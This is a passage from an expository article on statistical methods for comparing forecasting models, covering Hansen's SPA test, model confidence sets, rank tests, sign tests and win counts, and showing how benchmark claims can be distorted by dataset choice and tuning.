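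Suppose an analyst tests ten independent methods against a baseline and divides each method's lead by its standard error. If all ten are exactly as accurate as the baseline, the 5% critical value for the largest statistic is 2.57. If seven are far less accurate than the baseline, only the other three can beat it by chance, and the critical value drops to 2.12. In that case, an analyst who still used 2.57 would judge a method with a statistic of 2.3 not significant only because they had also tried seven bad methods.

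Erratic methods do more damage because White's statistic does not divide each lead by its standard error. Suppose nine methods have leads with a standard error of 5 units and a tenth has a lead with a standard error of 40. The tenth will produce nearly all the large maxima in the bootstrap, which pushes the critical value to about 66 units. Another method's lead of 20 units would then be far from significant, even though it is four times its standard error.

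Hansen's test of superior predictive ability (SPA), published in 2005, changes both features. It divides each lead by its standard error, and it no longer treats a method as a possible tie if the method trails the baseline by more than $\sqrt{2\ln\ln n}$ standard errors, which is 1.68 for 60 forecasts. Hansen found that White's test can be very conservative when the comparison includes methods inferior to the baseline, according to the survey *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (Masini, Medeiros and Mendes, 2021).

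A later hybrid test by Song (2012) combines two statistics to detect differences that both White's and Hansen's tests tend to miss. Kim shows that the hybrid test can reject a true null hypothesis more than 11% of the time at a nominal 5% level, in a simple case with two competitors, one as good as the baseline and one worse. Hansen's test therefore seems the better default.

A significant result from White's or Hansen's test indicates that at least one method beats the baseline but doesn't identify which. A stepwise version by Romano and Wolf (2005) lists the methods that beat the baseline. arch's *Module Reference* documents Python functions for both tests, the stepwise version and the model confidence set.

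### Which methods could be the best

Many comparisons have no natural baseline, or the baseline loses so badly that beating it proves little. The model confidence set, which contains the best method with a stated probability, is more useful there. Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), in *The Model Confidence Set*, build it by repeated testing and elimination:

1. Start with all the methods.
2. Compute the Diebold-Mariano statistic for every pair and take the largest absolute value.
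3. Use a block bootstrap to estimate how large this value would be by chance if all the remaining methods were equally accurate.
4. If the observed value is not significantly larger, stop. The remaining methods are the model confidence set.
5. Otherwise, remove the method with the worst result against any rival and return to step 2.

The paper's appendix, *Model Confidence Sets* (2011), shows how to compute standard errors from the same resamples, which avoids estimating a full covariance matrix.

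The three-month column of the sales table shows how the loop works. The errors are 210 for A, 199 for B, 203 for C and 250 for the seasonal naive baseline. For simplicity, this example uses a standard error of 8.56 units for every gap. The largest statistic is 51/8.56 = 5.96, for the baseline against B. The 10% critical value for four equally noisy methods in a large sample is about 2.29, so the loop removes the baseline. Among the other three, the largest statistic is 11/8.56 = 1.28, for A against B. This is below the critical value for three methods, about 2.05, so the loop stops with A, B and C in the 90% set. With only twelve origins, the critical values would be higher, but the result would be the same. The firm can rule out the baseline at this horizon but none of its own candidates.

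Repeated testing usually raises the chance of a false rejection. Hansen and colleagues' procedure avoids this because it stops at the first test that doesn't reject. In a long test period, any method it removes is an inferior one as long as inferior methods remain. The best method can be removed only after all the inferior ones are gone, and only if other methods are equally good. For a 90% set, the first test on these equally good methods has at most a 10% chance of a false rejection, and testing continues only if it rejects.

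The order of removal also gives each method a p-value, the largest from all the tests up to its removal. Hansen and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for the first eight methods removed.

| Order of removal | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value of the test | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| p-value of the method | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

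The third test has a p-value of 0.02, but the loop reaches it only if the second test rejects, which requires a significance level above 0.04. The bottom row gives the set for any confidence level. The 95% set leaves out the first four methods, and the 90% set leaves out the first six. As with an ordinary p-value, 0.25 is not the probability that the eighth method is best.

A large set usually means that the test period had too little information to separate the methods, not that they are equally good. Poor methods do less harm here than in the Reality Check, because the loop removes them before it compares the good ones. But adding many good methods makes each later test harder to pass, because the largest of more statistics is higher by chance. The set also depends on the candidates, so it can't rule out a better method outside the table.

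Software often includes a second version of the procedure, which compares each method with the average of all the methods instead of with each of the others. Hansen, Nason and Lunde (2014), in *Corrigendum to “The Model Confidence Set”*, advise against it because it produces larger sets. They wrote the correction after Niels Aka found a programming error while trying to replicate their simulations. The error affected one of the original paper's two simulation studies and its comparison of inflation forecasts, and the corrected results are in the corrigendum.

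### Ten models on 59 monthly series

In *4Cast Lab*, a paper on free forecasting software, Gogas (2026) reports how often these tests reject on real data. He randomly drew 60 monthly series from the M4 forecasting competition and left out one that the software couldn't handle. The software fitted ten models to each series, including linear regression, random forests and a neural network. It kept the last 20% of each series, a median of 62 months, for testing. The baseline was either the last value or the training mean, whichever forecast better on the training data. It was nearly always the last value.

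| Result | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the ten on the test data beats the baseline | 78% | 83% | 85% | 68% |
| Model chosen on the training data beats the baseline | 69% | 69% | 61% | 36% |
| The same, with a significant Diebold-Mariano test | 44% | 47% | 39% | 8% |
| Hansen's test over all ten models rejects | 47% | 56% | 51% | 29% |
| Reality Check over all ten models rejects | 20% | 17% | 14% | 3% |
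| Average size of the 90% model confidence set | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

The percentages are shares of the 59 series, tested at the 5% significance level. Hansen's test rejected two to ten times as often as White's Reality Check on the same forecasts. The ten models include poor competitors, which weaken the Reality Check. For example, the random forest's average scaled error at one month was 1.50, against 0.83 for the last-value forecast, because tree-based models fitted to the level of a series can't extrapolate a trend.

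On a typical series, the model confidence set ruled out a little over half of the models and left four or five that could be the best. The sets were smallest at the 12-month horizon, where the other tests found the least evidence against the baseline. This may be because the tree-based models did so badly there that they were easy to eliminate. It may also be because the bootstrap could not measure the noise reliably from about 62 heavily overlapping forecasts, which contain only around five separate years.

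Gogas compares models by RMSE and tests them on squared errors, so these figures don't apply directly to a table of MAEs. Absolute errors, whose differentials are often less noisy, might have given smaller sets on some series and different best models on others.

For the second and third rows, the software instead picks one of the ten models by its errors on validation periods within the training data, then uses the test data once, to compare that model with the baseline. Because the choice didn't depend on the test outcomes, this is a single comparison fixed in advance and needs no correction for the other nine models. The method works less well when the validation data are a poor guide. At 12 months, the chosen model beat the baseline on only 36% of the series, although at least one of the ten did so on 68%.

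Gogas also ran the tests on simulated series for which he knew the right answer. In 200 of the datasets, the series was a random walk, whose last value is the best possible forecast. In 32% of these datasets, the best of the ten models still had a lower error over 60 test months than the last-value forecast. This share would be much higher if the models were as good as the baseline, but they tend to be worse because their parameters have to be estimated. Hansen's test rejected in 1% to 5% of these datasets, depending on the predictors. In another 100 datasets, the predictors explained 30% of the variance of the monthly changes, and Hansen's test detected an improvement in 43%. The Reality Check did not reject in any of the study's 400 datasets, including these 100.

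The simulation also exposed a bug in the software. If no model beats the baseline, the statistic in Hansen's test is zero and the p-value should be one. The software counted only resamples strictly above zero and reported a p-value near zero, so it reported a significant improvement over the baseline in 22% and 32% of the datasets in the two random-walk designs. Earlier checks against other software missed the bug because they covered only cases in which some model beat the baseline. Anyone who writes or installs such a test can check for this bug by using a baseline that beats every candidate.

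Even a long test period may not clearly separate the models, as happened with the US unemployment rate, a real series in the study. It had 185 test months, and at 12 months ahead gradient boosting, a tree-based method, had an RMSE 19% below that of the last-value forecast. But Hansen's test gave a p-value of 0.12, and all ten models stayed in the 90% set at every horizon. Unemployment jumped from 4.4% to 14.8% in April 2020, and that one shock dominates the squared errors. Gogas treats the apparent advantage of tree-based models as a hypothesis to test on new data, which seems right.

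### Average ranks over many series

The tests so far measure noise over time, and each needs a run of forecasts from the same series. Benchmarks often have dozens of datasets with only a few test windows each, so researchers treat the datasets as the repeated observations and compare the methods' ranks.

The Friedman test is the usual starting point. On each of $N$ datasets, the analyst ranks the $k$ methods from 1 (lowest error) to $k$ and then averages each method's ranks. If the methods were equally good, every average rank $\bar R_j$ would be close to $(k+1)/2$. The statistic measures how far they are from it:

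$$\chi^2_F=\frac{12N}{k(k+1)}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(\bar R_j-\frac{k+1}{2}\right)^2$$

With enough datasets, the Friedman statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom when the $k$ methods perform equally well. Ranks don't require a common error scale, and one disastrous forecast can move a method down by at most $k-1$ places.

A significant result shows only that the methods are not all equal. To find out which ones differ, Nemenyi's test compares the gap between two average ranks with a critical distance,

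$$CD=q\,\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $q$ allows for the number of pairs. At the 5% level it is 1.96 for two methods, 2.73 for five and 3.39 for 15. In a 2005 reanalysis of the M3 forecasting competition, Koning and colleagues used a related comparison with the best method. It puts an interval of half the critical distance on each side of every average rank, and a method is significantly worse than the best if the two intervals don't overlap.

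In *EpiCastBench*, Panja, Li and colleagues (2026) apply both steps to infectious disease forecasts. They collected 40 datasets of case counts for diseases including COVID-19, dengue and influenza, and compared 15 models at three horizons. The shortest horizon is 7 days, 4 weeks or 6 months, depending on how often the data arrive. The table gives the average ranks by MASE of eight models at that horizon.

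| Model | Average rank | Distance from the best |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.04 | – |
| TimesFM | 2.43 | 0.39 |
| KAN | 5.66 | 3.62 |
| Random forest | 6.04 | 4.00 |
| XGBoost | 6.28 | 4.24 |
| DLinear | 8.79 | 6.75 |
| Last value | 10.29 | 8.25 |
| N-BEATS | 11.83 | 9.79 |

The Friedman statistic from all 15 ranks is about 234, well above the 1% critical value of 29. Panja and colleagues report p-values below 0.01 at every horizon and for all four error measures. For 15 methods and 40 datasets, the square root in the formula equals one, so the critical distance is 3.39. The two pretrained models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, don't differ significantly. KAN, a small neural network, is significantly worse than Chronos-2 but not TimesFM, because its average rank is only 3.23 higher than TimesFM's. Such results are common with critical distances, so "not significantly different" doesn't divide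 methods into separate groups.

Ranks suit these data because some errors are so large that a single dataset would dominate a plain average. For weekly dengue cases in Taiwan, for example, the scaled error was 0.15 for TimesFM and 4,175 for the neural network N-BEATS.

The critical distance assumes that the 40 datasets are independent, but 21 of them are about COVID-19, and most of those cover overlapping months of the same pandemic. If the 40 datasets contained only as much information as 20 independent ones, the critical distance would be 4.80, and KAN, the random forest and XGBoost would no longer be significantly worse than Chronos-2. The other models were also trained with default settings, which for the neural networks meant 50 passes through the data, so some of the gap may reflect a lack of tuning. The two pretrained models' lead over most of the others is large enough to remain significant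 despite the overlap between datasets, but the test can't show how much of it is due to tuning.

### When other methods decide the result

Average ranks have a more basic flaw. The comparison between two methods depends on which other methods are in the table, as Benavoli, Corani and Mangili objected in 2016.

Suppose A and B each have the lower error on 15 of 30 products. Compared on their own, both have an average rank of 1.5. Suppose the comparison then includes three more methods. On the products where A beats B, all three do worse than both. On the products where B beats A, all three do worse than B but better than A. A is then first 15 times and last 15 times, for an average rank of 3.0, while B is first 15 times and second 15 times, for an average of 1.5. The critical distance for five methods and 30 products is 1.11, so B is significantly better than A, although neither method's forecasts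 have changed. Adding three different methods could instead have made A significantly better than B.

If three other methods fall between B and A, A probably missed by a wide margin. But the number of methods in the gap is a haphazard measure of its size, and an author can unintentionally affect the result by choosing which methods to include.

Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend tests that use only the two methods' own errors, such as the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. The analyst takes the difference between the two methods' errors on each dataset, ranks the differences by size while ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of those that favour each method. Suppose A's scaled errors minus B's on eight products are

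0.09, 0.07, −0.02, 0.05, 0.01, −0.03, 0.06, 0.04.

The two negative differences have ranks 2 and 3, so the ranks in A's favour sum to 5 out of 36. If the differences were symmetric around zero, each rank would be equally likely to count for either method, and 10 of the 256 possible patterns of signs would give a sum of 5 or less. The two-sided p-value is 20/256, or 0.08. A sign test, which uses only B's six wins out of eight, would give 0.29. The errors need to be on a common scale before the analyst subtracts them.

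Testing every pair brings back the problem of multiple comparisons, which Holm's correction handles better than Bonferroni's. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Four methods make six pairs. If the p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.009, 0.020, 0.030 and 0.400, the first three are below their thresholds of 0.0083, 0.0100 and 0.0125. The fourth exceeds 0.0167, so neither it nor the fifth is significant, although both are below 0.05. Bonferroni's correction would use 0.0083 throughout and accept only the first two, with the same protection against false findings. In Gogas's study, Holm's correction reduced the share of series with a significant lead over the baseline from 44% to 39% at one month and from 8% to 5% at twelve months.

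Changing the set of methods changes $m$, so results under Holm's correction still depend partly on the other methods. But the change affects only how strong the evidence must be, and can't turn a tie into a win.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting based on Solana Digital Asset Dataset*, use this combination to compare forecasts of the market value of cryptocurrency tokens three days ahead. They run a Friedman test on the ranks within each series, then Wilcoxon tests on pairs of models, corrected for the number of pairs. PatchTST had the best overall rank, followed closely by a version of Chronos fine-tuned on the data. The dataset covers 1,584 tokens over a single year. They report that trading peaked across the whole market in November 2024 and January 2025, so a test that treats the tokens as independent probably overstates the evidence.

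If all the series cover the same dates, an analyst can avoid assuming that errors are independent across series by averaging each method's scaled errors over the series at every forecast origin. The analyst can then build a model confidence set from the resulting sequences of losses, one per method, with a block bootstrap over time. Shocks that hit many series together stay in the averages, so they increase the estimated noise, as they should. However, the strength of the evidence then depends on the number of origins instead of the number of series, and the method doesn't work for a benchmark with a single test window per series.

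## What win counts show and what they hide

Many papers report neither a confidence set nor a rank test. Instead, they count the cells of the error table in which each method has the lowest error, and present the method with the most wins as the new state of the art. The count is quick to check and works across datasets with unrelated units. However, it doesn't show how large each win was, and its strength as evidence depends on how many of the cells are independent.

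### The sign test

The simplest test for a win count compares two methods. Under its null hypothesis, each comparison is like the toss of a fair coin, so both methods are equally likely to win and one result doesn't affect the next. If one method wins $K$ of $N$ comparisons, and $K$ is more than half of $N$, the two-sided p-value is twice the chance of $K$ or more heads:

$$p=\frac{2}{2^{N}}\sum_{k=K}^{N}\binom{N}{k}$$

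In the sales example, B was closer than A at 9 of the 12 three-month origins. Of the 4,096 possible sequences of 12 coin tosses, 299 have nine or more heads, so the two-sided p-value is 0.15. B would have needed ten wins for significance at the 5% level, according to the critical values in DelSole and Tippett's *Forecast Comparison Based on Random Walks* (2016).

The sign test can favour the method with the higher MAE. In the earlier variant, where A beats B by one unit at 11 origins and loses by 143 at the twelfth, it would favour A with a p-value of 0.006. Its null hypothesis is that the median loss differential is zero, whereas the gap in MAE is the mean loss differential. A firm that pays for every unit of error should care about the mean.

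### Cells that move together

Suppose a new method beats its closest rival in 24 of the 32 cells of a table with eight datasets and four horizons. If the cells were independent, the p-value would be 0.007. But the four horizons of a dataset use the same test months and often the same model design, and in most published tables the errors averaged at longer horizons include those at shorter ones. If the four horizons always agreed, the table would hold only eight results, and the 24 wins would amount to six datasets out of eight, with a p-value of 0.29.

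Most tables are somewhere in between. If the wins in any two cells of the same dataset have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the count under the null hypothesis is

$$\text{Var}(K)=\frac{N}{4}\,(1+3\rho)$$

With 24 wins out of 32, a normal approximation puts the p-value above 5% once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.3.

How the wins are spread across datasets also matters. If the method wins three of the four horizons on every dataset, it still has 24 wins, but it is ahead on all eight datasets, and a sign test over datasets gives a p-value of 0.008. Giving each dataset one vote, based on its average error over the horizons or on the majority of its cells, is therefore a better default than counting cells, and it doesn't require an estimate of $\rho$.

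Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, used this approach to test how much pretrained models depend on long inputs. They ran four models on 70 tasks from GIFT-Eval, a public leaderboard, once with the documented input length and once with only 512 steps. For two of the models, TimesFM-2.5 and Toto, the shorter input raised the error on 64 of the 70 tasks. Treating the tasks as independent would give a p-value of around $10^{-13}$. However, the tasks come from only 14 data sources, and the error rose in 13 of them, which gives a far more believable one-sided p-value of 0.0009 and still supports the conclusion.

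Datasets that supply several tasks also distort win counts, even when no statistical test is applied. GIFT-Eval has 97 tasks from 28 datasets, and four of those datasets supply eight tasks each. A model that suits these four datasets would win 32 tasks, about a third of the total.

Shared shocks can also make datasets with different names dependent. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, compared 24 methods with the one their company uses in production, which adjusts last year's figure for the same month by recent momentum. The data are monthly sales to 1,887 business customers of the company's marketplace for field technicians. Forecasting six months ahead from eight origins gave 11,516 blocks, one for each customer and origin. Nineteen methods were significantly better than the production method when the test pooled all the monthly errors.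 To allow for shared shocks, Islam and Mohammed averaged the differences across customers within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All nineteen results remained significant, but the leads were large, and narrower leads might not have remained significant.

### The size of each win

In the same study, LightGBM, a tree-based method, had a lower scaled error than the production method in 7,443 of the 11,516 blocks, or 65%. But a Diebold-Mariano test on the pooled absolute errors found LightGBM significantly worse (p = 0.0096). A method can win most blocks and still have a higher total error, because large misses in a minority of blocks can outweigh many small gains. Scaling probably explains part of the disagreement between the count and the test, because LightGBM also had the lower average scaled error, 0.908 against 1.090.

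The methods that beat the production method most often also ranked differently by wins than by average error. The pretrained model FlowState won 76% of its blocks, the highest share, but ranked sixth by average scaled error. DeepAR, a neural network trained on all the customers together, had the lowest average error and won 75% of the blocks it could forecast.

### Wins created by rounding

Published tables usually show three decimals, and a win count based on them can include wins too small to be meaningful. Errors of 0.3914 and 0.3916 appear as 0.391 and 0.392, so the first method gets a win for a gap of 0.0002. Errors of 0.3916 and 0.3924 both appear as 0.392 and count as a tie, although the gap is four times as large. A printed difference of 0.001 can represent any true gap from almost zero to almost 0.002.

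Authors can avoid the arbitrary ties that rounding creates by counting wins from the unrounded errors. *Timestral* does so for its pairwise win rates and gives each model half a win for an exact tie. But a gap of 0.0002 still counts as a full win. In *Position*, a preprint on how researchers evaluate long-range forecasting models, Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2025) advise against solving this by counting only the individually significant wins, because doing so adds an arbitrary threshold and makes the sign test less reliable.

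### Adding or removing a rival

A count of lowest entries also depends on which methods are in the table. Suppose X has the lowest error in 20 of 32 cells and Y in the other 12. If the table also includes X2, a slightly modified X that beats the original in half of those 20 cells, X and X2 have ten lowest entries each and Y leads with 12, although neither X nor Y has changed. Authors who include several variants of a strong rival and only one version of their own method can therefore rank first by accident.

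A win count between two methods depends only on those two, but an average over all opponents can reverse their order when other entries change. Shchur and colleagues list this as a weakness of *fev-bench*'s win rate, along with its insensitivity to the size of the gaps. Sikder and Pillutla replayed the public history of four leaderboards and looked for pairs of top-ten entries whose order reversed although nobody had rerun either one. Under rules that score each entry against the others, such as average rank, they found 43 reversals in 31 of 226 updates. On *fev-bench*, an unrelated submission on 14 October 2026 swapped second and third place. Under rules that use only an entry's own errors, such as the geometric mean of its scaled errors, they found no reversals.

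The reversed pairs were already close, so the two models in each pair probably had similar accuracy. But papers cite leaderboard ranks as evidence of progress, and in these cases the rank depended on who else had submitted.

### Five models that each beat their rivals

Brigato and colleagues began with the top five models on TSLib, a widely used benchmark for long-range forecasting. For each model, they collected the share of cells it won across the usual four horizons in the paper that introduced it.

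| Model | Cells won on MSE | Cells won on MAE |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 50.0% | 16.7% |
| PatchTST | 87.5% | 59.4% |
| TimeMixer, common settings | 93.8% | 100% |
| TimeMixer, tuned settings | 81.2% | 81.2% |
| iTransformer | 33.3% | 47.2% |
| TimeXer | 85.7% | 60.7% |

The iTransformer paper averaged over the four horizons and combined the four electricity-transformer datasets into one before counting wins. This raised its share on MSE from 33.3% to 71.4%, or five wins out of seven, and its share on MAE from 47.2% to 85.7%, with the same forecasts. Averaging first can turn many narrow losses and a few clear wins into a single win, as in the firm's sales table, where C loses to B at three of four horizons but has the lower average. The paper justified combining the four datasets by their similarity, which is reasonable, since related datasets shouldn't count four times. But the two counts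 measure different things, and readers can't see how much they differ if a paper reports only the more flattering one.

Brigato and colleagues then tested the five models under equal conditions. They used 14 datasets from energy, economics, transport, health and environmental monitoring, ranging from 7,588 to 72.6 million data points. For each model they ran 40 tuning trials, searching over input length, learning rate, number of layers and model size, and chose the settings with the lowest validation loss. They trained the chosen model from three random starting points and reported the average and the best result. In total they trained more than 3,500 networks.

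No model dominated. Five equally good models would each have an expected average rank of 3, and by MAE the average ranks ran from 2.86 for iTransformer to 3.14 for PatchTST. The original papers reported much more lopsided shares of wins. Those shares don't contradict each other, since a later model can be better than earlier ones, but the new results suggest that much of each reported advantage came from the experimental setup.

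Unequal tuning is one likely source. On the weather data at 96 steps, tuning cut DLinear's squared error by 15%, from 0.198 to 0.168. Earlier papers that ran it with common settings reported 0.195 or 0.196, while those that tuned it reported 0.176.

### Dropping one horizon or one dataset

Brigato and colleagues also showed how easily an author could change which model ranks first by leaving out a horizon. For six datasets (the four electricity-transformer sets, weather and exchange rates), they removed one horizon at a time and averaged the squared errors over the rest. The table also shows the average over all four horizons for comparison.

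| Horizon removed | DLinear | PatchTST | TimeXer | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.422 | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| 96 | 0.486 | 0.438 | 0.435 | 0.437 |
| 192 | 0.462 | 0.420 | 0.417 | 0.418 |
| 336 | 0.335 | 0.357 | 0.360 | 0.371 |
| 720 | 0.406 | 0.322 | 0.323 | 0.318 |

TimeXer leads when the 96-step or 192-step column is removed, DLinear when the 336-step column is, and iTransformer when the 720-step column is. The gaps among the last three models are mostly a few thousandths, so small changes can reorder them. DLinear jumps from last to first solely because of its exchange-rate results. Removing the 336-step column deletes its worst result, a squared error of 2.21 against 0.89 to 1.15 for the other three models, but keeps one of its best, 0.57 at 720 steps against about 1.5.

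MotorImagery, a health dataset with 64 variables, had an even larger effect on the full comparison. Averaged over all 14 datasets, iTransformer's squared error was 0.57, compared with 0.71 for TimeXer, 0.74 for PatchTST and 0.80 for DLinear. Without MotorImagery, the four errors were 0.48, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Nearly all of iTransformer's lead came from that dataset, where its error was 1.69 and the others' were between 3.6 and 4.6. A win count would have recorded this as one win for iTransformer and hidden the study's most interesting result, that the choice of model mattered a great deal on this kind of data.

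In 2026 Brigato and colleagues published a journal version, *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*, which extends the comparison to eight models on 14 datasets, with about 5,000 trained networks. They again found that small changes to the setup or the metric could overturn the claim that new models improve on older ones.

### Checking 11 wins out of 14

The 2025 preprint also introduces a sixth model, iPatch, to show how a claim of progress can look convincing. iPatch adds features of PatchTST to iTransformer. It had the best average rank of the six, 3.07, and the second-lowest average MSE and MAE, and many papers would have declared it the winner. A Friedman test on the ranks gave a statistic of 1.14 and a p-value of 0.95, so there was no evidence that any of the six differed. But with six models and 14 datasets, the critical distance between two average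 ranks is about 2.0, so the test could only have detected large differences.

Brigato and colleagues then ran a sign test on every pair of models. The only significant result was that iPatch beat iTransformer, winning on 11 of the 14 datasets with a reported p-value of 0.05. They concluded that an upgraded model can be shown to beat its predecessor even when no model is best overall.

The exact two-sided p-value for 11 wins out of 14 is 940/16,384, or 0.057, just above the threshold. DelSole and Tippett's critical values also require 12 wins out of 14. Six models make 15 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them would require 13 wins. The result falls slightly short even without this correction, which one could argue is unnecessary because iPatch was designed to improve on iTransformer, so this was the only comparison that mattered.

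The average squared errors behind the count show how uneven the wins and losses were.

| Dataset | iTransformer | iPatch | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BenzeneConcentration | 0.0117 | 0.0100 | −14.5% |
| PedestrianCounts | 0.2947 | 0.2842 | −3.6% |
| Weather | 0.2385 | 0.2320 | −2.7% |
| ETTm2 | 0.1661 | 0.1636 | −1.5% |
| BeijingAir | 0.5801 | 0.5724 | −1.3% |
| ETTh1 | 0.4244 | 0.4192 | −1.2% |
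| KDDCup2018 | 1.0882 | 1.0793 | −0.8% |
| ETTm1 | 0.4080 | 0.4051 | −0.7% |
| ETTh2 | 0.3784 | 0.3779 | −0.13% |
| TDBrain | 0.9783 | 0.9773 | −0.10% |
| AustraliaRainfall | 0.8493 | 0.8489 | −0.05% |
| Electricity | 0.1655 | 0.1734 | +4.8% |
| Exchange | 0.6995 | 0.7849 | +12.2% |
| MotorImagery | 1.6916 | 2.1346 | +26.2% |

Eight of iPatch's 11 wins are by 1.5% or less, while its three losses are by 5%, 12% and 26%. The geometric mean of the 14 error ratios is 1.008, so iPatch's error is about 0.8% higher than iTransformer's on average. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on the percentage differences, which partly accounts for their size, gives a p-value of about 0.35. On MAE, iPatch also wins 11 datasets and loses the same three.

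Rounding would also change the count. At three decimals, ETTh2 and AustraliaRainfall become ties, which leaves nine wins, three losses and two ties. DelSole and Tippett drop ties, which gives 9 out of 12 and a p-value of 0.15. Brigato and colleagues split them evenly between the two models, which gives 10 out of 14 and a p-value of 0.18.

The 14 datasets aren't all independent either. ETTh1 and ETTm1 are hourly and 15-minute readings from the same transformer, and ETTh2 and ETTm2 are the same for a second transformer. If each transformer counts once, iPatch has 9 wins out of 12. With any one of these adjustments, the result is no longer significant, so the evidence that iPatch improves on iTransformer is weak.

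### Choosing the datasets

Removing a horizon or a dataset is a small change compared with choosing the whole collection. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of datasets can affect which method ranks first. They compared seven classical methods, such as exponential smoothing, and six neural networks on 13 benchmark datasets, using a percentage error. They then checked, for each method, whether some smaller collection of those datasets would put it first.

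With four datasets, reportedly the number most studies use, 46% of the methods (six of the 13) could come first, and 77% could reach the top three. With three datasets, the shares were 54% and 92%. With six datasets, about 40% fewer methods could come first than with three, but 77% could still reach the top three.

Across all the datasets, the neural network NHITS and the classical method ETS had the best median ranks. ETS was steadier, with one poor result, while NHITS ranked as low as tenth on some datasets. Two other neural networks, TCN and Informer, ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth. Yet an author could have presented Informer as the best method with a selection of up to five datasets, and TCN with a selection of up to six.

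The 46% measures what an author could do by searching all 715 ways to choose four datasets from 13, where a method needs to come first in only one of them. It is not the chance that a typical study names the wrong winner, and an author who picked four datasets without looking at the results would be misled less often. The problem is still serious because readers see only the chosen datasets and can't tell how the author chose them. Such a search also invalidates the p-value of a sign test.

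The best protection against selective choice of datasets is to use every dataset in a public collection, or to fix the list in advance and explain any omission. Several of the 13 datasets are monthly, quarterly or yearly data from the same forecasting competition, so a longer list does not always cover a wider range of data.

### When counting is the better choice

Despite these problems, counts are less distorted than averages by a few extreme errors. In Brigato and colleagues' experiments, TimeMixer failed to train properly on the exchange-rate data, and its average squared error there was 33,705. This raised its average over all 14 datasets to 2,408, while the other models had averages below one. TimeMixer's average therefore doesn't show how well it did on the other 13 datasets. In the pairwise counts, the failure added only one loss against each of the other models, and TimeMixer still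 beat each of them on six to eight of the 14 datasets. A user would also want to know about the failure, so it should appear next to the count.

Win counts also don't require a common scale, so you can include a dataset in megawatts and another in hospital admissions in the same test without choosing a baseline. You can count wins even if the only record is which forecast was judged better. The Diebold-Mariano test requires the differences to have a finite variance, but the sign test doesn't. The sign test's p-value is also exact for small samples if the comparisons are independent.

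If the differences are normally distributed, the sign test is less powerful than a test of the mean and needs about 57% more observations to detect the same gap. The sign test can be more powerful if large differences are more common than under a normal distribution. For example, it needs only half as many observations as a test of the mean if the differences follow a double exponential distribution, which has heavier tails.

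### Plotting wins over time

A total also hides when the wins occurred. DelSole and Tippett's solution is to plot the count as a random walk. The line moves up one step each time the first forecast is closer to the outcome and down one step each time the second is closer. After $N$ comparisons with $K$ wins, its height is

$$d_N=K-(N-K)=2K-N$$

If the forecasts are equally good and the comparisons are independent, the line's height after $N$ comparisons has a 95% chance of being within about $\pm1.96\sqrt N$. If the line ends outside this band, the sign test is significant. A change in slope suggests that one forecast has improved relative to the other.

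For B against A at three months, the random walk goes 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 5, 6. B's final lead of 6 is inside the ±6.8 band for 12 origins, so it is not significant. The random walk rises more steadily than the running total of the loss differentials, because every win moves it by the same amount. An analyst who plots both can see whether a lead comes from frequent wins or from a few big ones.

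DelSole and Tippett applied the method to forecasts of Niño-3.4, an index of sea surface temperature in the tropical Pacific used to track El Niño. Climate models at US and Canadian research centres made the forecasts about two and a half months ahead. They corrected each model's average error using data from 1982 to 1998 and compared the forecasts from January 1999 onwards. Within a few years, the American model CFSv2 was significantly worse than every other model. DelSole and Tippett attribute this to a change in October 1998, when new satellite data entered the system that sets the model's starting conditions and made the old correction wrong.

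That comparison started just after the change, whose date a forecaster would not normally know. When the researchers started the plot in 1982 instead, its slope changed visibly around 2000, so a forecaster would have seen the problem without knowing the date in advance. In the plots, a simple regression on the index's own recent value was also significantly better than all but two of the climate models.

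The band gives the right error rate only at one end point chosen in advance. In real-time monitoring, an analyst who checks the line repeatedly has more chances to see it outside the band. Ten evenly spaced checks raise the chance of at least one false alarm from 5% to about 19%, and a fair random walk is certain to leave the band eventually. The band is also inaccurate for very short series. In the sales example, the line reaches 4 after four origins, just beyond the limit of 3.92, but the exact p-value for four wins out of four is 0.125.

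Autocorrelation is the more serious limitation, because it produces longer runs of wins than coin tosses would. DelSole and Tippett tried several corrections, such as skipping months, but found that errors could remain correlated even after 12 months and that the conclusions depended on the correction. They therefore apply the test unchanged and state its null hypothesis as independent tosses of a fair coin. A significant result may mean that one forecast is better, or only that wins come in runs.

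They argue that such a result is useful either way, because a forecaster can give more weight to last month's winner if it tends to win again. That works only if the runs continue, and in the sales data B's lead tended to reverse within three months. For the firm, the plot is most reliable in the one-month column, where forecasts from successive origins don't overlap.

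## How large a gap must be to be detected and to matter

Sign tests and Diebold-Mariano tests assess whether chance could explain a gap between two methods, not whether the gap is large enough to matter. On short test periods they often miss gaps that would matter to the user, and on millions of errors they can detect gaps too small for anyone to act on. Before running a test, an analyst should therefore know the smallest gap it can reliably detect and the smallest gap that matters to the user.

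### How many origins a test needs

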